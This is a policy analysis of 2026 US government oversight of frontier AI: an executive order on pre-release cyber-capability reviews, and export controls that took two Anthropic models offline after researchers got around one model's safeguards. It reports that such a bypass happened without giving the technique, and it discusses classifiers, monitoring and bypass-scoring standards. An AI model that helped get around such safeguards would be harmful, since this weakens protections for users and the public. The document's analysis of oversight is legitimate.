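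A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which can use the model before the public does.

The order counts the 30 days for review back from a model's release to partners, though news reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. It doesn't limit how long the partners then have the model to themselves. If the government took all 30 days and the partners had three weeks, the public would wait 51 days.

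Section 3(c) says that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the text. Section 5 also says the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government, so a developer can't sue simply because officials have ignored section 3(c).

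### Earlier agreements and a 90-day draft

Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST, CAISI's parent body, access to major new models for testing before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

By June, Google, xAI and Microsoft were also giving the government early access, according to a New York Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. Meta was the only holdout, and officials were urging it to join. The order gave this practice a formal basis and shifted authority towards the security agencies. It doesn't mention CAISI, and it lists the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, as only one of the bodies to be consulted.

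The White House had considered a stronger version. In May, *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (Tom's Hardware) relayed reports that some officials wanted the government to see new models first, but not to have the power to block their release. A later draft gave the government 90 days with each model. Industry figures and advisers, including David Sacks, lobbied against it, and Trump called off the first signing.

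The final order cut the period to "up to" 30 days. Sacks called this "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He said everyone in the discussions he had joined agreed to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, not incremental new versions of existing models.

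### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Three weeks later, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies on June 26. All were based in the United States, though their overseas employees could also use the model, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*.

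OpenAI agreed but objected in public, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from customers, including network defenders. It said it was cooperating because this seemed the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch. The preview had lasted at least 12 days.

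Officials limited GPT-5.6 more than a month before the August 1 deadline for the classified threshold. The limit applied to all three versions of the model: Sol, Terra and Luna. Terra, the middle version, performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. Even Sol, the strongest, did not reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's safety framework, according to The Telegraph India's *Sol searching*.

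Officials had some grounds for caution. OpenAI said that Sol performed about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing roughly a third as many tokens, and that all three versions became much better at hacking tasks when they spent more effort on reasoning. If Mythos Preview counted as a step-change, Sol arguably did too, despite its modest version number.

It is less clear who chose the 20 companies. Axios's source called them "government-approved", but OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. In mid-July, CNBC reported that a new mechanism could give the White House a decisive say over who gets early access. The Greek news site Reporter said that even Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak might then need government approval for their partners.

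A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve or reject releases, that all cooperation is voluntary, and that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models. However, the order provides for the government to help select the trusted partners, so the government could have considerable influence over who gets a model first even if the official's account is accurate.

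### A framework few people have read

The White House finished its framework for these reviews by August 1, an official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to an Axios report cited in tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. But on August 4, just before a White House briefing, those three companies and Meta had not seen the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

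Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials at the briefing told the companies they would not publish the framework, but would hold a public event to promote it later that month. Outsiders have had to rely on leaks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports a large exception for lower-cost "open" models.

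*Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, relays what three people connected to the order told Axios. They said that the government reviews only closed models, in secure environments, and that the developer's own employees face limits on using the model during the 30 days. If that is correct, the review could slow work on the developer's next model as well as delay the launch of the current one.

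In September, Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review and that the process was "productive". The public knows about this review only because he mentioned it. Neither the developer nor the government has to publish the results of a review or say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Companies that wanted early access also lacked information. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership in the trusted-partner programme possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress were pressing for the framework's release by early October.

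The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because UK AISI relies on developers for early access to models. Altman has said that working closely with UK AISI will become more important, so OpenAI at least seems to expect that work to continue.

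### Gold Eagle

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, twelve days after the deadline. Companies can voluntarily report flaws to it. The clearinghouse checks the reports, helps different groups avoid scanning the same software, and decides which repairs are most urgent. The White House said at the launch that the clearinghouse had already begun receiving reports.

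In August, CISA and the Treasury added software, also called Gold Eagle, that sorts vulnerability reports and removes duplicates before they reach CISA's existing disclosure system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. This should save some time for the overstretched people who check and repair flaws, but Gold Eagle can't require companies to fix them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

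The clearinghouse's funding and legal protections were also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for it in its 2027 budget. According to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, Congress had authorised the main legal protections for companies that share such information only until September 30, 2026. The order also doesn't specify whether the NSA, which helped to set up the clearinghouse, may use a reported flaw for spying before the software's maker has fixed it. That might matter to a company that sells software abroad when it decides whether to report a flaw.

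### What happens to a developer that declines

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the system licensing in all but name. It argues that after the order disclaimed licensing, the government forced two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI then waited for permission to release GPT-5.6 widely. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also used the phrase "de facto licensing regime" in comments to Semafor. A more restrained analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" but says it builds significant new institutions.

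The administration can reply that developers were already sharing models before the order, and that the order does not punish a developer for leaving. The table compares the system with an ordinary licence.

| Feature of a licence | Executive Order 14409 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has to apply | No | OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to officials and submitted Astra for review |
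| Release without approval is illegal | No | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 until it got a "green light" |
| The standards are public | No, the tests are classified | The whole framework was still secret in mid-October |
| There is a penalty for going ahead | No | The government used export law against Anthropic, but not for refusing a review |
| A refusal comes with reasons and a right of appeal | No | No such procedure is public |

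Formally, a developer that declines review can release its model at any time. Meta, the closest real example, had reportedly refused to share its models for testing, and there is no public sign that the government punished it. Officials invited it to the August briefing, and it later signed the White House's September accord. Meta's case is a weak test, however, because nobody outside the government knows whether any model it withheld from testing would have passed the NSA's threshold.

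Anthropic was among the developers already giving the government early access when the government acted against it, and the reported concern was that users could get around its models' safeguards. The case therefore shows that the government can act against a company that cooperates, which may worry developers more than punishment for refusing a review. The Center for American Progress treats the action as a warning to companies that don't comply, but the case doesn't show that refusing a review brings punishment.

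OpenAI did not need to expect punishment to decide that cooperation was sensible. Suppose that a review delays a model's release by d days, and that refusing the review raises the chance of a government shutdown by p. The shutdown would last s days, and every day without sales costs the same. Cooperating is then cheaper if

p > d/s.

A shorter review requires a smaller threat of shutdown to make cooperation worthwhile. If a shutdown would last a hypothetical 120 days and the review delays release by 90 days, as in the earlier draft, a developer should cooperate only if refusing raises the risk of a shutdown by more than 75 percentage points. The threshold falls to 25 points for a delay of 30 days and to 10 points for a delay of 12 days, the minimum length of the GPT-5.6 preview.

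A short review is also easier to accept freely. If the government tests a model while the developer is finishing its own tests, d may be zero, and even a company that isn't afraid to refuse might join to learn what the NSA can find. This supports Sacks' view that the 30-day limit makes cooperation practical, but it also makes a developer's participation weak evidence of whether it felt free to refuse.

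Developers that sell to the government face more pressure to accept review. TechTarget says it is unclear whether review will be voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or bid for their contracts. Review does seem voluntary for a developer whose models are unremarkable at hacking. A developer with a model like Mythos can legally decline, but doing so is risky, and how risky depends on officials' discretion. In one respect, such a developer is worse off than it would be under a licensing law, because it has no formal license denial to challenge in court.

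### Secrecy and favouritism

The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score below the threshold, and a published test might reveal which kinds of attack the NSA worries about most. These concerns don't apply to the review procedure. Developers need to know whom to contact, how long the review will take and how the government chooses partners, and none of this would help a hacker. The official quoted by tportal came close to conceding this by saying that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

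Secrecy also affects competition, because a company that missed the briefing has to decide whether to join a programme whose terms it can't read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. If the leaks are right, the framework exempts those developers' models, which gives them an advantage over larger competitors, but they can't plan around the exemption without knowing its limits.

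The choice of trusted partners creates the clearest opportunity for favouritism. A bank with early access can repair its systems before a rival bank can, and a software company can start building products on the new model. The Center for American Progress suggests that an administration could give one party's national committee a new model before an election and secretly deny it to the other party's. An administration could also approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while delaying a competitor's.

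There is no evidence that either has happened. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 also count against the theory that the administration was only punishing Anthropic, since OpenAI had better relations with the administration. But Judge Lin's finding that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic makes the concern reasonable. Publishing the list of partners and the reasons for choosing them would make favouritism easier to detect. Hackers might also use the list to choose which companies to attack to get at the model, so publishing it after a delay could be a fair compromise.

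### Is 30 days the right length?

Thirty days should be enough to run most tests. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed less than a day to solve AISI's hardest simulated network. Interpreting the results takes longer. A developer may also keep improving a model after giving the government a copy, so a later checkpoint could cross a threshold that the tested one did not reach.

Defenders need more time. GPT-5.6's partners had roughly 12 days before its approval, but patching a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks on average. A review can let the government learn what a model can do without giving hospitals or water companies time to prepare. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The tools help most if these organizations get them before the general release.

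A longer review would reduce the American lead, as Sacks has warned. A one-month delay is between a seventh and a quarter of the lag that AISI measured for open-weight models. But delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow research, and it also postpones when rivals can start to distil the model. A review would reduce the lead much more if the reported limits on the developer's own employees were strict.

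### What a cyber threshold misses

The order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities. Two advantages of this narrow scope are that the NSA has the right experts and that most models do not need review.

However, the threshold would not cover a model that could help design a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. According to CBS News, Anthropic said in September that it had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to such weapons. The threshold also doesn't measure whether a model follows instructions, so it would not have caught the problem that made OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

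The review period also never begins for a model that a company keeps for its own staff, because the 30 days count back from a planned release to partners. Yet a model can do damage without being released, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

The reported exemption for open models is also hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are public. The exemption may make sense while the best open models are well below the threshold, but they will eventually pass it if it stays where it is. A closed model would then face a review that an equally capable open model could skip.

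### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term the administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Microsoft, which had been sharing its models with the government, did not sign. The accord covers some of what the order leaves out. The companies promise to monitor their models during training as well as after release, to look for biological and chemical dangers, and to make sure models don't break into other systems.

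At each company, an internal team and an independent auditor will each check that these controls work, and a board committee will oversee everyone involved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The text says that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

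On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Members of the force met the accord's signatories on December 3 and set dates for parts of it, CNA reports.

| Date | What is due |
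|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting its controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Minimum internal standards for the controls are in place, and each company aims to have held a board committee meeting on its compliance |
| February 1, 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force's report, counting 120 days from the announcement |

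The auditors will be in place a month before the minimum standards are due, so they could help improve the controls early. But each company hires its own auditor, and the accord does not specify a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. So one company could pass an easy audit while a more careful company failed a hard one. The signatories plan to develop shared standards and best practices at regular meetings, which may eventually make their audits comparable.

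A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. The deadlines are public, though, so journalists and members of Congress can ask in January who the auditors are. They can't check compliance with the August framework this way because they don't know what it requires.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress could replace these voluntary arrangements with a law that specifies what happens when a developer declines review. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. It also describes a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which includes security testing for frontier models. In June, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft, possibly the same one, that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state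 AI laws.

The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the government's power over models. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. This would give the executive branch an explicit power that the order disclaims. Companies like Anthropic or OpenAI would also have a published rule to rely on and could challenge the decision to restrict a model.

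## Export controls on a running model

Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department used export law to take two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. Export law mostly deals with things that leave the country, such as machines, software and blueprints. The models stayed on their servers while customers sent them questions, so the department had to treat a customer's conversation with a model as a kind of export.

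### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American law on exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. If BIS controls an item, a seller may need a licence to send it to certain countries or customers. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

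Sending a controlled item abroad is an export, and so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule, which treats such a release as a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign engineer who learns in Texas how to build a missile part can use that knowledge in their own country without carrying anything across the border. Anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident generally counts as foreign, including a German researcher who works for Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa.

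BIS usually controls items through published rules. It can also privately notify a single company, through an "is-informed" letter, that certain transactions now need a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without prior public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, often before publishing a broader rule.

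### From chips to weights

Until 2026, export controls on AI were mostly controls on hardware. In October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) reports that the restrictions drew "remarkably little media attention" because ChatGPT did not exist yet. Nvidia then designed slower chips just within the limits, and BIS tightened the limits a year later. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that BIS was still sending Nvidia is-informed letters about China in 2025.

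In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to model weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, but not weights that were already public. It also capped chip exports to many countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". So in June 2026 no published rule required Anthropic to have a licence for anything it was doing with Fable or Mythos.

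The 2025 rule had a public threshold and gave companies months to prepare. It was also narrower in one respect, because it controlled the transfer of model weights but not customers' use of a model.

### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected.

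On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the issue on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking skills of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

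An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". The Commerce Department's letter did not arrive until 5:21 p.m., though some later accounts attribute the 90-minute deadline to it. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times.

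Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. Even a good check would have been risky with so many users. If 100 million of them were foreign and the check wrongly cleared one in a thousand, the company would have made 100,000 unlicensed exports. By about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

When Amodei phoned Lutnick that night and said the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The government had no general power to recall an AI model, so it used a power over foreigners that would have the same effect, even though on paper any American, including a criminal, could have kept using Fable.

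Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA rejected the company's first changes as inadequate. On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which also says that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

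Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with tighter safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for testing.

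### What the government and Anthropic said

The two sides agreed that someone had reportedly got around Fable's safeguards, but disagreed about how much this mattered. David Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. According to his account, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly used export law after it refused.

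Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the bypass narrow and says it unlocked no capabilities that other public models lacked. The company later reported that several weaker models, including its own and OpenAI's, had reproduced the results in tests. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the change.

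Anthropic has the better evidence about the bypass itself, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. But officials may have been worried about the next bypass. Only Fable's safeguards kept ordinary customers from using the hacking skills of Mythos, and Anthropic itself says that no developer can make safeguards perfect. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar Mythos had set, which would explain why the government left them alone. That reasoning would justify giving a small hole in Fable's safeguards more attention than the same hole in a weaker model's, but it does not explain why the government could not wait for a few days of testing.

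Officials also had an older grievance about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. An Anthropic source says the company quickly cut off a telecommunications customer when asked. The NSA was reportedly already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. But an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in its talks with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

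Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The letter came little more than a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent, so any evaluation of this bypass must have been quick.

### Is using a model an export?

To justify the letter, the department had to show three things, each open to dispute: that the models were items it could control, that letting someone use a model counted as an export, and that its stated reasons supported a worldwide restriction.

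A model's weights fit export control law best. Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in the online journal Lawfare, calls them "the actual technology item itself". Customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees and could bar some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

The department went further and treated the whole model as controlled technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says this was the first time that had happened. The regulations define technology as information needed for some other item, and the letter did not identify one. The definition includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, so it can't have been meant to refer to chatbots.

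The second step is harder for the government. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in June. BIS also explained in 2016 that being able to access technology does not by itself count as a release of it. Fable users see its answers but don't see its weights or source code.

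The government could reply that a model's answers let a rival copy it through distillation. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though programmers can often work backwards from it to something like the source code. If sharing object code doesn't count as releasing the source code just because someone could laboriously reconstruct it, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should turn a model's answers into a release of the model.

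A more promising argument is that some answers are controlled technology. An answer that explains how to build a regulated hacking tool might be "information necessary" to develop it, and the user undoubtedly receives the answer. Rozenshtein thinks the law arguably reaches that far. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, including their answers about cooking and tax returns. To defend a restriction that broad, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

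In the third step, Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about diversion to foreign military intelligence. The regulation names particular countries, such as China and Russia, but he applied it to every foreign person, including Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He also cited a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that concern to justify controls on every foreign person.

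Congress seems to have doubted that the department already had this power. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending in June. The bill and BIS's own opinions make the department's reading look weak, although legislators sometimes clarify powers that agencies already have. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

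Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for software that its maker has already distributed widely. But that is hard to reconcile with its best argument, which is that users receive no part of the model when they use it. If so, Anthropic has not distributed the model to them.

Courts have had little opportunity to settle any of this. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. The government withdrew the controls a week later, and judges are often reluctant to rule on an order that no longer applies.

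### Criteria and notice

Even if a court upheld the department's reading of the law, developers would not know which models need a licence. The June letter had no test score, list of forbidden abilities or level of safeguards that Anthropic or its competitors could have used to work out whether their models needed one. The official who told Axios that anything at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration did not say how to measure that level.

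Amodei had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a frontier model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Consistent with this position, Anthropic objected to the process in June without denying that the state should have such a power.

Is-informed letters also skip some internal checks. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed this letter and did not have to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. A Republican member, Keith Self, also questioned the bureau's priorities. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national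 security".

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical thresholds that concern it under 0Y521, a temporary category on its public control list for items it has not yet classified. This would be slower than sending a letter but much faster than passing a new law, and it would treat all developers alike.

A standard for scoring bypasses would also help, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little work it needs, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the June bypass would score very low on the first criterion. Although that score would suit the company, the criterion is sensible because a bypass adds little danger if it unlocks only what a free model already offers.

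### Was it worth doing?

The best argument for the directive is speed. If Fable's safeguards had failed badly, attackers around the world could have used Mythos's skills within hours, and no court or legislature acts that fast. The government got both models offline less than five hours after the letter arrived. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the legal argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is just the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

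Officials also got Anthropic to improve its classifier and agree to closer testing. The safety benefit is less clear, because the blocked technique seems to have offered attackers little, and the new filter makes Fable less useful to honest programmers. The promise of earlier access may be more valuable, although Anthropic had already been giving the government early access.

The controls harmed some of the people the government wanted to protect. American network defenders, including parts of the NSA, lost their best tool, and some allies began to doubt that they could depend on American AI. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, considers those doubts justified and the increase in risk overstated.

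Critics also feared that the ban would push customers towards China. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that restrictions of this kind would leave the United States behind and would not trouble criminals. Three weeks were too few to test this prediction. But a foreign company that can lose access to a hosted American model overnight has a reason to prefer an open-weight model that it can keep, and Chinese developers make the leading ones.

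In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, Reinsch compares technological competition to a marathon, which a runner can win by running faster or by tripping the other runner. He thinks running faster is better. The June directive is unusual even among measures that hinder a competitor, because the US government used it to hinder an American company.

On balance, the case for some emergency power is much stronger than the case for how the government used it in June. A real emergency would justify shutting a model down for a few days while experts examined the evidence. Fable was offline for nearly three weeks over a bypass whose importance the government never publicly explained.

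### What happened with encryption

The United States has tried to control the export of software before. In the early 1990s, the government classed strong encryption as a munition because it could hide foreign messages from American intelligence. Companies could easily get export approval only for products with short keys. Netscape therefore offered its browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and with 40-bit keys to most foreigners.

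The controls left ordinary foreign users with encryption that used 40-bit keys, which have 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find such a key in three and a half hours. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key would take 2^88 times as long, far longer than the age of the universe.

Anyone abroad who wanted strong encryption could still get it. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and copies soon spread overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him. The rules did not restrict printed books, so his supporters published PGP's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program. Foreign companies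 also sold strong encryption, so American companies complained that the rules were losing them customers without keeping encryption from foreign buyers.

The government also lost in court in 1999, when a federal appeals panel ruled that source code was a form of speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's decision, but the government removed most of the restrictions in January 2000.

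The controls did delay the spread of strong encryption in everyday products for much of the decade, which presumably helped American eavesdroppers. But many servers went on accepting the weak keys that the controls had required for exported software, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make modern browsers use them.

| Why encryption controls failed | A model on the company's computers | An open-weight model |
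|---|---|---|
| People could copy the software and take it abroad | Not a problem unless somebody steals the weights | The same problem |
| Foreigners could get similar products elsewhere | A problem once rivals catch up | A problem at once if a foreign model is as good |
| Courts gave published code some protection as speech | Uncertain, because the company publishes no code | A stronger objection, because the developer publishes the model itself |
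| American companies lost foreign sales | The same problem | Less of a problem, because anyone can download the weights free |

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls "can only function where physical chokepoints exist". That explains well what happened with PGP, since no official could have switched off every copy. But a model like Fable does have a chokepoint in the servers that run it, and Anthropic switched Fable off in an evening. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* likewise distinguishes such models from software that people can download, copy and transfer.

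Foreign alternatives are a better reason to doubt controls on hosted models. Graylin and Rosenwasser, also writing in Lawfare, argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. A government can cut off one model immediately, but that doesn't stop Chinese or European developers from building a similar one. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind on AISI's tests, so a control on a hosted model can give defenders a few extra months. An American control on Kimi K3 would not give them any extra time, because the developer is Chinese and published the weights.

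A future directive might work more like Netscape's two browsers. Netscape could offer foreigners a weaker product because it tried to separate them from Americans before anyone downloaded anything. Anthropic couldn't do this in June, so American customers lost Fable along with everyone else and had good reason to complain. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If it can identify foreign users next time, the government could cut off only them, and the order would be much easier to keep in place. Kessler has already told Congress that developers who don't follow the path in the June executive order now know BIS has "tools at our disposal".

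## How governments without a frontier developer respond

Most governments have no company like Anthropic or OpenAI on their territory, so network defenders who need a frontier model have to get it from a foreign company. That company can refuse, and its home government can overrule its decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview, and in June the American government made Anthropic switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

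Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, complained that British researchers had been studying Fable, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. The model had been available for only three days, so the hospital pilots can't have got far, but a hospital that had relied on it for years would have lost access with just as little warning.

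Customers who bought the models through another company also lost access. Alliancy's *Le kill switch sur Fable 5 et Mythos 5 replace la géopolitique* reports that the models disappeared from cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. The cutoff did not affect hackers using open-weight models.

### Power over a hub

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how a state can turn this kind of dependence into coercive power. Global networks often run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut an opponent off from the network (the "chokepoint effect") or watch the hub's traffic (the "panopticon effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. American officials used its records to trace terrorist funding after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American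 and European pressure.

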